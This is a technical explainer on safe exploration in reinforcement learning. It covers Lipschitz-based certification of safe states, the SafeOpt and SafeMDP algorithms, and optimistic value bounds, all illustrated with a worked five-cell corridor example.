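# Optimistic value estimates for deciding which states are safe to explore

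## The problem of learning without entering an unsafe state

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and over time shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms work by trial and error, so the agent finds out that an action is bad by taking it. This is unacceptable for a robot that a single fall can wreck. Safe exploration is the study of how agents can avoid dangerous states while they learn.

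The usual example is a Mars rover. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) describes one sent without high-resolution images of the terrain, so safe ground has to be identified after it arrives. A rover that stayed parked would be safe but would accomplish nothing. The agent therefore has to learn two unknown functions, one for reward and one for safety. Mistakes about safety are more serious: visiting an uninteresting patch of ground wastes some time, while driving onto a steep one can end the mission. One family of methods keeps a growing set of states certified safe with high probability, and uses an upper bound on the best achievable value to decide where in that set to go and which states to certify next.

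### States, policies and value

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to another, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward, regardless of how the agent got there (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In general the outcome of an action can be random, but Wachi and Sui assume deterministic moves that the agent knows in advance.

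They add to this a safety function $g$, which scores how safe each state is. A state $s$ is safe when $g(s) \ge h$, where $h$ is a threshold the designer sets. The agent knows $h$ but not $g$. It starts with a safe seed $S_0$, a set of states it already knows to be safe.

A corridor of five cells shows how these pieces fit together. The agent can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is. It receives a cell's reward each time it arrives or stays there, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.9, the threshold $h$ is 0 and the seed is {1, 2}.

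| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True safety $g$ | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| True reward $r$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Cell 5 has the highest reward and is the only unsafe cell. The agent can't see this table. When it visits a cell, it learns the reward exactly and the safety score to within 0.2. To keep the arithmetic clean, the estimate always equals the true score, so after a visit to cell 2 the agent knows that $g(2)$ lies between 2.2 and 2.6. It also knows that $g$ changes by at most 1.5 from one cell to the next. (The largest actual change is 1.3, between cells 3 and 4.)

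A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value at a state $s_0$ is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent collects by following it from there:

$$V^\pi(s_0) = r(s_1) + \gamma\, r(s_2) + \gamma^2 r(s_3) + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps from now counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Since no reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a value above $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

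Wachi and Sui include the current state's reward in their objective, but their equation for the optimal value starts with the next state's reward, as above. The first quantity equals $r(s_0)$ plus $\gamma$ times the second, so both conventions rank policies in the same order, though the numbers differ.

The equation for the optimal value is the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{s'} \left[\, r(s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\right]$$

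Here $s'$ ranges over the safe states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one move. In words, the best value from here is the next reward plus the discounted best value from the place where the agent lands, for the best choice of next state. In the corridor one can solve it by hand, starting at the good end:

- In cell 4 the best action is to stay, for 0.8 at every step: $V^*(4) = 0.8/(1-0.9) = 8$.
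- From cell 3 the agent moves right: $V^*(3) = 0.8 + 0.9 \times 8 = 8$.
- From cell 2: $V^*(2) = 0.3 + 0.9 \times 8 = 7.5$.
- From cell 1: $V^*(1) = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 7.5 = 6.85$.

In larger problems a computer does this by value iteration, which starts from any guess and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard guarantee that after $k$ rounds the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. Starting from a guess of zero everywhere, value iteration takes 64 rounds to bring every value in the corridor within 0.01 of the exact solution.

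An agent that never leaves the seed does much worse. Its best plan is to sit in cell 1 and collect 0.2 per step, which is worth 2.0. From cell 2, its best plan is to step left first, which is also worth 2.0. Without any safety constraint, the value of cell 2 would be 9.12, because the agent could walk to cell 5 and stay there. The constraint lowers that value to 7.5, and the agent's lack of knowledge lowers it further to 2.0. Learning can recover only the second loss, which is 5.5, compared with 1.62 for the first.

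In the literature, $V^*$ is usually defined over a slightly smaller set of states than all the safe ones. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) defines a reference set as the largest set that any method with the same assumptions could certify as safe with measurements accurate only up to some error $\varepsilon$. If there were a safe, high-reward cell 6 beyond cell 5, no agent could reach it without passing through an unsafe cell, so it would be unfair to judge the agent against a standard that included it. With a measurement error of 0.2, the corridor's reference set is cells 1 to 4, and the values above need no correction.

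### Why the agent needs a seed and some regularity

Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless unless the agent starts in a safe location. The agent has to be somewhere at the first step, and if it knows nothing about any state, even staying put could be unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues also require a path between any two states in the initial safe set $S_0$ that stays inside the set. This condition is mild because a single state with an action that leads back to itself satisfies it.

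A seed alone isn't enough for the agent to explore safely beyond it, though. Suppose $g$ could be any function, and consider two corridors that differ only in cell 3, with $g(3) = 1.9$ in the good corridor and $g(3) = -50$ in the bad one. An agent that has stayed in cells 1 and 2 has made the same measurements in both, so any method that enters cell 3 in the good corridor also enters it in the bad one. A method that is safe in both corridors therefore never leaves the seed, and has to settle for 2.0 in a corridor where 7.5 is available. Better measurements of cells 1 and 2 don't help, since even perfect ones would be the same in both corridors.

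A limit on how fast $g$ can change rules out the bad corridor. This limit is a Lipschitz constant $L$, which means $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. In the corridor $L = 1.5$, so a cell next to one with a score of at least 2.2 can't have a score of −50.

The agent has to know the Lipschitz constant. Every function on a finite set of states has one (the bad corridor's is 52.4), so assuming only that one exists does not restrict $g$. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, therefore assume a known $L$ and nothing further about the shape of $g$. Turchetta and colleagues and Wachi and Sui assume more. They model $g$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions that gives an estimate and a margin of error at every state, and they bound how irregular $g$ can be relative to that model.

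In each case, safety depends partly on assumptions that do not come from the data. An agent that wrongly took $L$ to be 0.3 would know after visiting cell 4 that $g(4)$ is at least 0.4, conclude that $g(5)$ is at least 0.1, and enter cell 5 believing it had proved the cell safe.

### A limit at every step or a limit on the total

The requirement here is that $g(s_t) \ge h$ at every step $t$. A lot of work under the name of safe reinforcement learning requires something else. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go through seven common constraints, and one of the most popular puts a limit $\xi$ on the expected total of a cost $c$:

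$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le \xi$$

Let the cost in the corridor be 1 for every step in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, with a limit of 1. An agent that starts in cell 2 can walk to cell 5 in three steps and then turn back, for a discounted cost of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The constraint permits this, and it also permits a policy that decides at the start, with probability 1/8, to go to cell 5 and stay there forever. The discounted cost of doing so is 7.29, but the policy's average cost is only 0.91. The per-step constraint forbids both policies.

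Constraining an average is reasonable when harm accumulates and small amounts are tolerable. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives examples where it isn't, such as a robot's distance from obstacles or the size of each drug dose.

The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe visits, because every run that enters an unsafe state adds at least one visit to the count. A method that keeps the expected number below 0.05 therefore also keeps the probability below 0.05. The converse does not hold, since an agent that enters cell 5 in one run out of 100, and then stays for 50 steps, has a probability of 0.01 but an expected number of 0.5. For this reason, Wachi and colleagues call the constraint on the expected number a conservative approximation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the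 same idea to build a cost function whose total-cost constraint implies the probabilistic one. The implication is exact without discounting and has a small error otherwise. The paper also notes that the two constraints are not equivalent.

The timing of the constraint may matter even more than its form. Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms for total cost typically aim for safety after learning has converged, while algorithms for per-step constraints typically guarantee it during training as well. If the limit $\xi$ were set to zero, the finished policy would avoid cell 5 as strictly as under the per-step rule. But an algorithm that reaches this policy only at the end of training may have visited cell 5 many times before then.

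The two surveys disagree about which kind of constraint is easier to handle. The 2025 survey calls per-step constraints significantly harder, because the policy must stay in the safe region regardless of randomness. Wachi and colleagues call them easier, both theoretically and empirically. When moves are known and deterministic, the difficulty caused by randomness mostly goes away. The agent can check the constraint one state at a time, without tracking the cost it has already incurred. The remaining difficulty is that the agent doesn't know $g$.

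### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" covers

Measurements of $g$ contain noise, so no finite number of them gives certainty. Murali and colleagues instead prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $g(s_t) \ge h$ at every step $t$. Here $\delta$ bounds the chance of any unsafe step in the whole run, however long it is. If $\delta = 0.05$, a run has at least a 95% chance of containing no unsafe step.

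A separate 95% guarantee for each step would be far weaker. If the steps failed independently, the chance of getting through 100 of them without a failure would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%.

To get the joint guarantee, Murali and colleagues start from a bound for one state and one function ($r$ or $g$) that has at most a probability $\delta'$ of ever failing during the run. With $|S|$ states there are $2|S|$ such bounds, and the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. Setting $\delta' = \delta/(2|S|)$ therefore keeps that probability at or below $\delta$. For the five cells of the corridor and $\delta = 0.05$, each bound may fail with probability at most 0.005. Whenever all the bounds hold, safety follows with certainty.

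In the remaining 5% of runs the guarantee is silent. It doesn't limit how many unsafe states the agent enters, or how bad they are. Nor does $\delta$ include the risk that an assumption such as the value of $L$ is wrong. (The corridor has no unlucky runs, since its estimates always equal the truth.)

### Optimism and pessimism

After some measurements, the agent has a confidence interval for each state, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability. The width of the interval measures how uncertain the agent still is. The interval for the safety of cell 2 is 2.2 to 2.6, so its width is 0.4. An agent is optimistic if it acts as if the upper bound were the true value, and pessimistic if it acts as if the lower bound were.

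Optimism was already a familiar rule of thumb when *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) justified it formally by showing that an agent that assumes the maximum reward in every unfamiliar situation either earns a near-optimal reward or learns efficiently. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) combined optimism with pessimism in SafeOpt, an algorithm for choosing among options such as medical therapies. SafeOpt tries only options that lower bounds certify as safe, and uses upper bounds to find those that could be the best or could lead to more safe options.

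The corridor shows why the agent should be optimistic about reward but pessimistic about safety. After visiting cells 1 and 2, the agent knows only that the rewards of the other cells lie between 0 and 1. If it is pessimistic about reward, it counts them as 0, stays in cell 1 for a value of 2.0, and never makes the visit that would correct its estimate. If it is optimistic, it counts them as 1 and tries to go right. If it is wrong, it loses a little reward but learns from the visit. Being wrong about safety is worse, because an agent that assumes cell 5 is safe discovers its mistake by entering an unsafe state. The agent therefore uses upper bounds on reward to choose a target and lower bounds on safety to decide which cells it may enter. At the start, its target is cell 3, and it has to establish from cells 1 and 2 that cell 3 is safe before going there.

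## How the set of certified safe states grows

To certify cell 3 from cells 1 and 2, the agent computes a lower bound on $g$ at a state it has measured and uses the Lipschitz constant to extend that bound to nearby states. Sui and colleagues developed this construction for SafeOpt, and the later methods keep most of it.

### From a measurement to a certificate

In each round $t$, the agent computes a confidence interval $Q_t(s)$ for every state $s$ from all its measurements so far. It then intersects this interval with the ones from earlier rounds:

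$$C_t(s) = Q_t(s) \cap C_{t-1}(s)$$

For states in the seed, $C_0(s) = [h, \infty)$, because the agent knows they are safe. For all other states, $C_0(s)$ is the whole real line. The lower end of $C_t(s)$ is $l_t(s)$, the upper end is $u_t(s)$, and the width is $w_t(s) = u_t(s) - l_t(s)$.

The intersection keeps the certified set from shrinking. Suppose the interval for cell 2 is 2.2 to 2.6 in one round, and unlucky measurements move it to 1.4 to 2.4 in the next. Without the intersection, the lower bound would drop to 1.4 and cell 3 would lose its certificate, possibly while the agent was standing in it. With the intersection, the interval becomes 2.2 to 2.4. If every interval contains the true value, so does their intersection. But if one of them is wrong, the error is permanent, because no later measurement can widen $C_t$.

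By the Lipschitz assumption, $g(s)$ is at least $g(s') - L\,d(s, s')$ for any other state $s'$, where $d$ is the distance between the two. A state $s$ therefore passes the safety test if the certified set of the previous round contains some $s'$ with

$$l_t(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

Let $S_t^-$ be the set of states that pass. In the corridor, $L = 1.5$ and $h = 0$. Before any measurement, the lower bound for cell 2 is 0, and cell 3 fails because $0 - 1.5$ is negative. After the agent measures cell 2, that bound is 2.2, and cell 3 passes because $2.2 - 1.5 = 0.7$. Cell 4 is two cells away from cell 2 and still fails, because $2.2 - 3 = -0.8$. Once the agent measures cell 3, the lower bound there is 1.7, and cell 4 passes because $1.7 - 1.5 = 0.2$.

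Cell 5 is never certified, because a cell needs a score of at least 1.5 before it can be used to certify its neighbour. The lower bound for cell 4 is 0.4, which gives $0.4 - 1.5 = -1.1$, and even an exact measurement would give only $0.6 - 1.5 = -0.9$.

### Safe states that are traps

SafeOpt can try any certified option at any time, but an agent in an MDP has to travel to a state and then continue from there. Turchetta and colleagues extended the construction to MDPs with an algorithm called SafeMDP.

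Suppose cell 4 were a slippery slope that the agent could enter from cell 3, but where its only action led to cell 5. Cell 4 would still have a score of 0.6, so it would be safe, and it would still pass the test after a measurement of cell 3. But an agent that entered it would have to move to cell 5, which is unsafe, on the next step.

The Mars terrain that Turchetta and colleagues used includes a crater that the rover can enter but not leave. The rover can drive down slopes that are too steep for it to climb, so safety depends on the direction of travel. They handle this by adding a state for each action, which gives every move its own safety score. When they ran a version of the algorithm that ignored whether the rover could return, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.

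SafeMDP therefore adds two conditions to the safety test. The first is reachability: the agent must be able to get to $s$ in one move from the previous certified set. The second is returnability: there must be a path from $s$ back to that set that stays inside $S_t^-$. To find the returnable states, the algorithm starts with the previous certified set, adds every state of $S_t^-$ that has an action leading into the collection, and repeats until nothing changes. With $|S|$ states this takes at most $|S|$ repetitions. The new certified set contains the states that meet all three conditions:

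$$X_t^- = S_t^- \cap R_{\text{reach}}(X_{t-1}^-) \cap \bar{R}_{\text{ret}}(S_t^-, X_{t-1}^-)$$

In the ordinary corridor, cell 4 has an action that leads back to cell 3, so cell 4 joins the certified set. In the slippery version, its only action leads to cell 5, which is not in the certified set, so cell 4 stays out.

Returnability is stricter than safety requires. Suppose cell 4 were a pit with a flat floor, where the agent could stay safely forever but not climb out. Staying there would bring 0.8 per step, for a value of 7.5 from cell 2. SafeMDP still excludes the pit, and the best remaining plan, staying in cell 3, is worth only 3 from cell 2. The condition makes sense for an agent whose task is to explore, since an agent stuck in a pit can't explore anything else.

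Turchetta and colleagues took the requirement of a way back from Moldovan and Abbeel, whose earlier method solves a large linear program at every time step. SafeMDP needs less computation because it separates the safety test from the search for paths. A similar condition appears in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025), where random disturbances affect the system and the learner certifies control rules instead of states. A rule qualifies if the system is very likely to be in the safe region at each moment and very likely to end where the operator can reset it. The learner then tries the most uncertain rule that meets both requirements.

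### Choosing what to measure

Many measurements of certified states are useless for expansion. An expander is a certified state whose measurement could lead to new certificates. To find the expanders, SafeMDP asks what would happen if the true score of a state turned out to be as high as its upper bound. A certified state $s$ is an expander if at least one state $s'$ outside $S_t^-$ satisfies

$$u_t(s) - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

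The agent picks the expander with the largest width $w_t(s)$, walks there along the shortest safe path, and takes a measurement. It stops when no expanders are left or when all of them have widths of at most $\varepsilon$.

At the start, cells 1 and 2 have no upper bound, so both are expanders with infinite width. Suppose the agent breaks the tie by picking cell 1 first.

| Cell measured | Interval for $g$ | Lower bound − 1.5 | Certified set afterwards | Expanders afterwards |
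|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 0.9 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.2 to 2.6 | 0.7 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.7 to 2.1 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −1.1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none |

Measuring cell 1 certifies only cell 2, which the agent already knew was safe. Cell 1 is then no longer an expander, because even a score of 2.8 there could not certify cell 3, two cells away ($2.8 - 3 = -0.2$). After the agent measures cell 4, even that cell's upper bound is too low to certify cell 5, so exploration ends.

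The rule chooses the most informative measurement but ignores how far the agent must travel to make it. Wachi and Sui point out that the agent could choose a path through uncertain states and measure them on the way. SafeOpt, which involves no travel, picks the option with the widest confidence interval among the expanders and the options that could still be the best. SafeMDP has no reward to maximize, so it considers only expanders.

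### Why the agent never enters an unsafe state

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the intervals $Q_t(s)$ contain the true $g(s)$ for all states and all rounds. If they do, one can prove by induction that the agent only visits safe states.

At the start, the agent is in the seed, which is safe. Now assume that at the end of round $t-1$ the agent is in the certified set and has visited only safe states. Take any state $s$ in $S_t^-$. By the definition of $S_t^-$, there is a state $s'$ in the previous certified set with

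$$h \le l_t(s') - L\,d(s, s') \le g(s') - L\,d(s, s') \le g(s)$$

The first inequality is the safety test. The second holds because the interval at $s'$ is correct, and the third because $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$. So every state in $S_t^-$ is safe. Turchetta and colleagues show that if the seed is connected, a path inside $S_t^-$ links any two certified states. The agent takes such a path to its target, so it passes only through safe states and ends the round in the certified set, which completes the induction.

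A long chain of certificates is as reliable as a short one because errors don't accumulate along it. The certificate for cell 4 is based on the measurement of cell 3, so it isn't affected by any error in the earlier step that used cell 2 to certify cell 3.

The proof doesn't use the rule for choosing targets, so the agent would be just as safe if it picked certified states at random or by their reward. The expanders and their widths affect only how quickly the certified set grows and whether it grows as far as it can.

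### Two kinds of interval

The proof requires correct intervals but doesn't depend on how the agent computes them. SafeOpt, SafeMDP and Wachi and Sui's algorithm use a Gaussian process. The user chooses a kernel $k(s, s')$, a function that describes how closely the values at two states go together. From $t$ measurements $y_t$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the process gives the estimate

$$\mu_t(s) = k_t(s)^\top (K_t + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y_t$$

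Here $k_t(s)$ lists the kernel values between $s$ and the measured states, $K_t$ contains the kernel values among the measured states, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A similar formula gives a standard deviation $\sigma_t(s)$, which is small near measured states and large far from them. The interval is

$$Q_t(s) = \left[\, \mu_{t-1}(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta_t}\, \sigma_{t-1}(s) \,\right]$$

The factor $\beta_t$ has to be large enough for all the intervals to be correct together. Turchetta and colleagues, like Sui and colleagues, set it to

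$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\, \gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

$B$ bounds how irregular $g$ is relative to the kernel, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can provide about $g$. The resulting interval is extremely cautious. For $t = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, it extends more than 200 standard deviations on each side of the estimate even if $\gamma_t$ is only 1. Wachi and Sui use a later formula without the factor of 300.

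Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a distance $\lambda$, the bandwidth. The agent only has to keep running sums for each state, so a new measurement takes the same time to process however many came before it. With a Gaussian process, the time per update grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

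If all measurements within the bandwidth get equal weight and there are $N$ of them, the interval extends on each side of the average by

$$\beta_t(s) = L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N} \sqrt{2 \ln\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\right)}$$

The symbol $\beta_t$ now stands for half the width of the interval, and $\sigma$ bounds the size of the noise. The second term shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The first is a bias that more data doesn't remove, because a measurement taken at distance $\lambda$ can differ from $g(s)$ by as much as $L\lambda$, and averaging many such measurements doesn't cancel that difference. The width of the Gaussian-process interval, by contrast, goes to zero on a finite set of states as the agent keeps measuring.

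The bias can stop exploration altogether. In the corridor with $\lambda = 1$, each cell's average includes its neighbours, and $L\lambda = 1.5$. An agent confined to cells 1 and 2 gets an average between 2.4 and 2.6 for cell 2, and so a lower bound below $2.6 - 1.5 = 1.1$. Certifying cell 3 requires a lower bound of at least 1.5 at cell 2, so the agent can go on measuring forever without leaving the seed.

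The reason is that the method penalizes distance twice, once as $L\lambda$ inside the interval and again as $L\,d$ in the safety test. Sui and colleagues describe a variant of SafeOpt that would help here because it also certifies any state whose own lower bound is at least $h$. In the corridor with $\lambda = 1$, the average for cell 3 uses the measurements of cell 2, and its lower bound approaches $2.4 - 1.5 = 0.9$, which is enough to certify cell 3. The measurements of cell 3 then bring the lower bound for cell 4 close to 0.4, which is also enough, but the bound for cell 5 never exceeds $0.6 - 1.5 = -0.9$. The safety proof still holds because the intervals of Murali and colleagues are correct for all states at once, including those the agent has never visited.

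The other solution is a smaller bandwidth. In a grid with a spacing of 1, if $\lambda$ is below 1, the average for a cell uses only that cell's measurements. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the agent then needs four measurements of a cell to know its score to within 0.2 if $\lambda = 0.001$, but 60 if $\lambda = 0.1$, and the extra 56 bring no benefit. On a grid like this, $\lambda$ should be either close to zero or at least 1, and a value of at least 1 only makes sense if $g$ changes slowly. In the experiments of Murali and colleagues, $L$ is 0.08 and $\lambda$ is 1, so the bias is only 0.08.

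With a Gaussian process, the same variant of SafeOpt can drop $L$ entirely, and Sui and colleagues note that this works in practice. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* argues for such an approach because the usual way of exploiting the constraint's regularity adds a critical parameter that the user has to set. Without $L$, safety depends entirely on the kernel and the bound $B$, which aren't obviously easier to get right. Murali and colleagues argue instead that a Lipschitz constant can be more intuitive to estimate from data.

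### How far the certified set grows

An agent that stayed in the seed would satisfy the safety proof, so a separate result has to show that the certified set becomes as large as it can. The standard of comparison is the reference set. Its definition uses the same three conditions as the certified set, but with the true score minus an error $\varepsilon$ in place of the lower bound:

$$g(s') - \varepsilon - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

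One starts from the seed $S_0$ and repeatedly adds every state that meets the conditions until the set stops growing. The result is $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it is the largest set that perfect measurements could certify.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, there is a round $t_0 \le t^*$ in which

$$\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0) \subseteq X_{t_0}^- \subseteq \bar{R}_0(S_0)$$

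The certified set eventually contains the whole reference set for accuracy $\varepsilon$, and it only ever contains states that perfect measurements could have certified.

The upper limit holds because $l_t(s') \le g(s')$, so any state that can be certified using a lower bound can also be certified using the true score. For the lower limit, suppose the certified set has stopped growing but some state of the reference set is still missing. Then there is a missing state $s$ and a certified state $s'$ with $g(s') - \varepsilon - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$. Since the upper bound at $s'$ is at least $g(s')$, $s'$ is an expander as long as $s$ fails the safety test. The agent keeps measuring the expander with the largest width, so after enough rounds the width at $s'$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The lower bound at $s'$ is then at least $g(s') - \varepsilon$, so $s$ passes the safety test. The same argument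 covers the states on the way back from $s$. The set must therefore grow again by at least one state, which can happen at most $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ times.

The number $t^*$ is the smallest integer that satisfies

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\,\gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{C\,|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\log(1 + \sigma^{-2})}$$

The bound is larger when there are more states to certify, more noise, or a stricter accuracy requirement. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the right-hand side and more than quadruples $t^*$, because $\beta_t$ and $\gamma_t$ also increase with $t$. If the kernel allows $g$ to change rapidly from state to state, $\gamma_t$ is larger and so is $t^*$.

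$t^*$ is useless as a forecast of how many measurements exploration will take. For the corridor, with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and a Gaussian process that treats the cells as independent with a prior variance of 1, the formula gives about 2.5 trillion measurements. The agent in the table finished the task in four. The theorem is useful because it shows that exploration doesn't get stuck before it has covered the reference set.

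$t^*$ counts only measurements, so it also leaves out the steps the agent takes between them. Wachi and Sui account for these steps by multiplying the right-hand side by the diameter of the MDP, the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. Their definition allows paths through uncertified states, but the agent has to stay within certified ones, and a detour around unsafe states can be longer. Murali and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the longest distance $D$ inside the certified set.

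Murali and colleagues prove a different kind of result, which depends on a chosen target $\bar\beta$ for the half-width of the intervals. The target has to be larger than the bias $L\lambda$. If a state needs $N_{\bar\beta}$ measurements to reach the target, their exploration phase ends after at most $D\,|S|\,N_{\bar\beta}$ moves. In the corridor with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\bar\beta = 0.2$, this is $3 \times 5 \times 4 = 60$ moves, which is far more realistic than 2.5 trillion.

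They don't prove that the certified set contains the reference set, but the argument above can be adapted to show that it does for $\varepsilon = 2\bar\beta$, if all certified states have widths of at most $2\bar\beta$ and the set has stopped growing. Because of the bias, this $\varepsilon$ is always greater than $2L\lambda$. In the corridor with $\lambda = 1$, it would be greater than 3, and the reference set would contain only the seed, which is where that agent got stuck.

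All of these guarantees are relative to a reference set that depends on $L$ and $\varepsilon$. If a cautious designer set $L$ to 2 in the corridor, the agent would remain safe, but it could no longer certify cell 4 from cell 3, because $1.9 - 2 < 0$. Cell 4 would drop out of the reference set, and the best value from cell 2 would fall from 7.5 to 3. The completeness theorem would still hold, so exploration would count as complete even though the agent never found the 0.8 reward.

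### States that could be safe and states that the agent could certify

The agent can also use upper bounds on safety to identify which uncertified states are still worth considering. Wachi and Sui call the set of these states the optimistic safe space, $X_t^+$.

One is whether a state could be safe. Since $g(s) \le g(s') + L\,d(s, s')$, the measurements rule this out only if some state $s'$ has an upper bound so low that $u_t(s') + L\,d(s, s') < h$. A state could be safe as long as, for every $s'$,

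$$u_t(s') + L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

The other is whether the agent could certify the state. This requires at least one $s'$ with

$$u_t(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$$

After all the measurements in the corridor, the upper bound for cell 4 is 0.8. Cell 5 could be safe, because $0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3$ is above 0 and the bounds from the other cells are looser. More measurements can't rule this out. The score of cell 4 is 0.6, so even perfect measurements would only show that $g(5)$ is at most 2.1, and the agent can't enter cell 5 to measure it directly. The agent also can't certify cell 5 from cell 4, because $0.8 - 1.5 = -0.7$ is below 0.

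Wachi and Sui's formula for $X_t^+$ has the minus sign, together with the conditions for reaching a state and returning from it. Their text, however, describes the set as all the states that may be safe, and the states outside it as "unsafe with high probability". Murali and colleagues use the same formula and description. The formula doesn't support this description, because it can leave out safe states. Suppose $g(5)$ were 1.0 instead of −0.5. Cell 5 would be safe and the Lipschitz constant would still hold, but the measurements of cells 1 to 4 wouldn't change, so the agent would still leave cell 5 out. Treating every state outside $X_t^+$ as unsafe would then mislabel cell 5.

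The formula has another problem because it updates $X_t^+$ from its own previous version. Murali and colleagues start the set at the seed, and it can grow by only one move per round, so in the first round it leaves out cell 4, which is safe and which the agent later certifies. Once an unmeasured state is in the set, its own membership keeps it there, because at distance zero the condition is just $u_t(s) \ge h$, which a state with no upper bound always satisfies. Cell 5 enters $X_t^+$ before the agent has measured cell 4, and then never leaves.

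This matters for the bound of $D\,|S|\,N_{\bar\beta}$ moves. Murali and colleagues define an expander as a certified state from which one action leads into $X_t^+$ but outside $X_t^-$. The agent measures the widest expander if there is one, but exploration ends only when every certified state is narrow enough. Suppose $\lambda$ is below 1 and the agent starts in cell 2. It moves right to cell 4, which stays an expander because cell 5 never leaves $X_t^+$. The agent then measures cell 4 every round and never returns to measure cell 1, so it never meets the stopping condition. The proof overlooks this case because it assumes that the target is always wider than $2\bar\beta$ during exploration. In their experiments, the exploration phase did end. Ignoring expanders that are already narrow enough would make the assumption true and restore the bound.

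A simple change to $X_t^+$ fixes its other problems. In each round, the agent starts from the current certified set, adds the states that it could certify if all the upper bounds were the true scores, and repeats this until there are no more states to add. In the first round, the possible set contains the entire corridor, and it loses cell 5 after the agent measures cell 4. As long as the intervals are correct, the upper bounds are at least as high as the true scores, so the possible set contains the reference set. The agent can therefore ignore everything outside the possible set without overlooking any state that counts towards $V^*$, even though some of the states it ignores may be safe.

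## How one-step bounds become a bound on optimal value

When exploration for safety ends, the agent has a set of states certified as safe but knows their rewards only roughly. It then plans as if every reward were at the upper end of its confidence interval. Suppose this plan has a computed value of 8.5, and the agent is sure to earn at least 8.0 by following it. If the optimal value can't exceed 8.5, the plan's true value is at most 0.5 below the optimum.

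The argument must show that the computed value is at least $V^*$ and that the agent earns almost that much. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) credits Strehl and colleagues with the general result that an algorithm whose values are optimistic with high probability, and accurate on the known parts of the model, follows a near-optimal policy in all but a polynomial number of steps. This property is called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

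### What the proof has to assume

Let $U(s)$ be the upper bound on the reward of state $s$, which is the estimated reward plus a bonus. Let $X^-$ be the certified set at the end of exploration, and $\bar{R}_\varepsilon$ the reference set. The optimistic value $J$ and the optimal value $V^*$ solve similar equations:

$$J(s) = \max_{s' \in X^-} \left[\, U(s') + \gamma J(s') \,\right], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_{s' \in \bar{R}_\varepsilon} \left[\, r(s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\right]$$

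In both, $s'$ must also be reachable from $s$ in one move. The proof that $J(s) \ge V^*(s)$ for every $s$ in the reference set needs two premises:

- The upper bounds hold, so $U(s) \ge r(s)$ at every state of the reference set.
- The certified set contains the reference set, so $\bar{R}_\varepsilon \subseteq X^-$.

In the corridor, either failure alone would put $J(2)$ far below the optimal 7.5. If $U(4)$ were 0.2 and all other rewards were known exactly, the plan with the highest estimated value would be to stay in cell 3. $J(2)$ would then be 3, and the plan would never take the agent to cell 4 to correct the mistake. If instead the certified set were still {1, 2}, $J(2)$ would be 2.0. A high upper bound for cell 4 wouldn't help, because no plan could include that cell.

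For the upper bounds, Wachi and Sui rely on Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), who prove in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true function stays within $\alpha_t$ standard deviations of the estimate, at all points and in all rounds at once. The factor is

$$\alpha_t = B + \sigma\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

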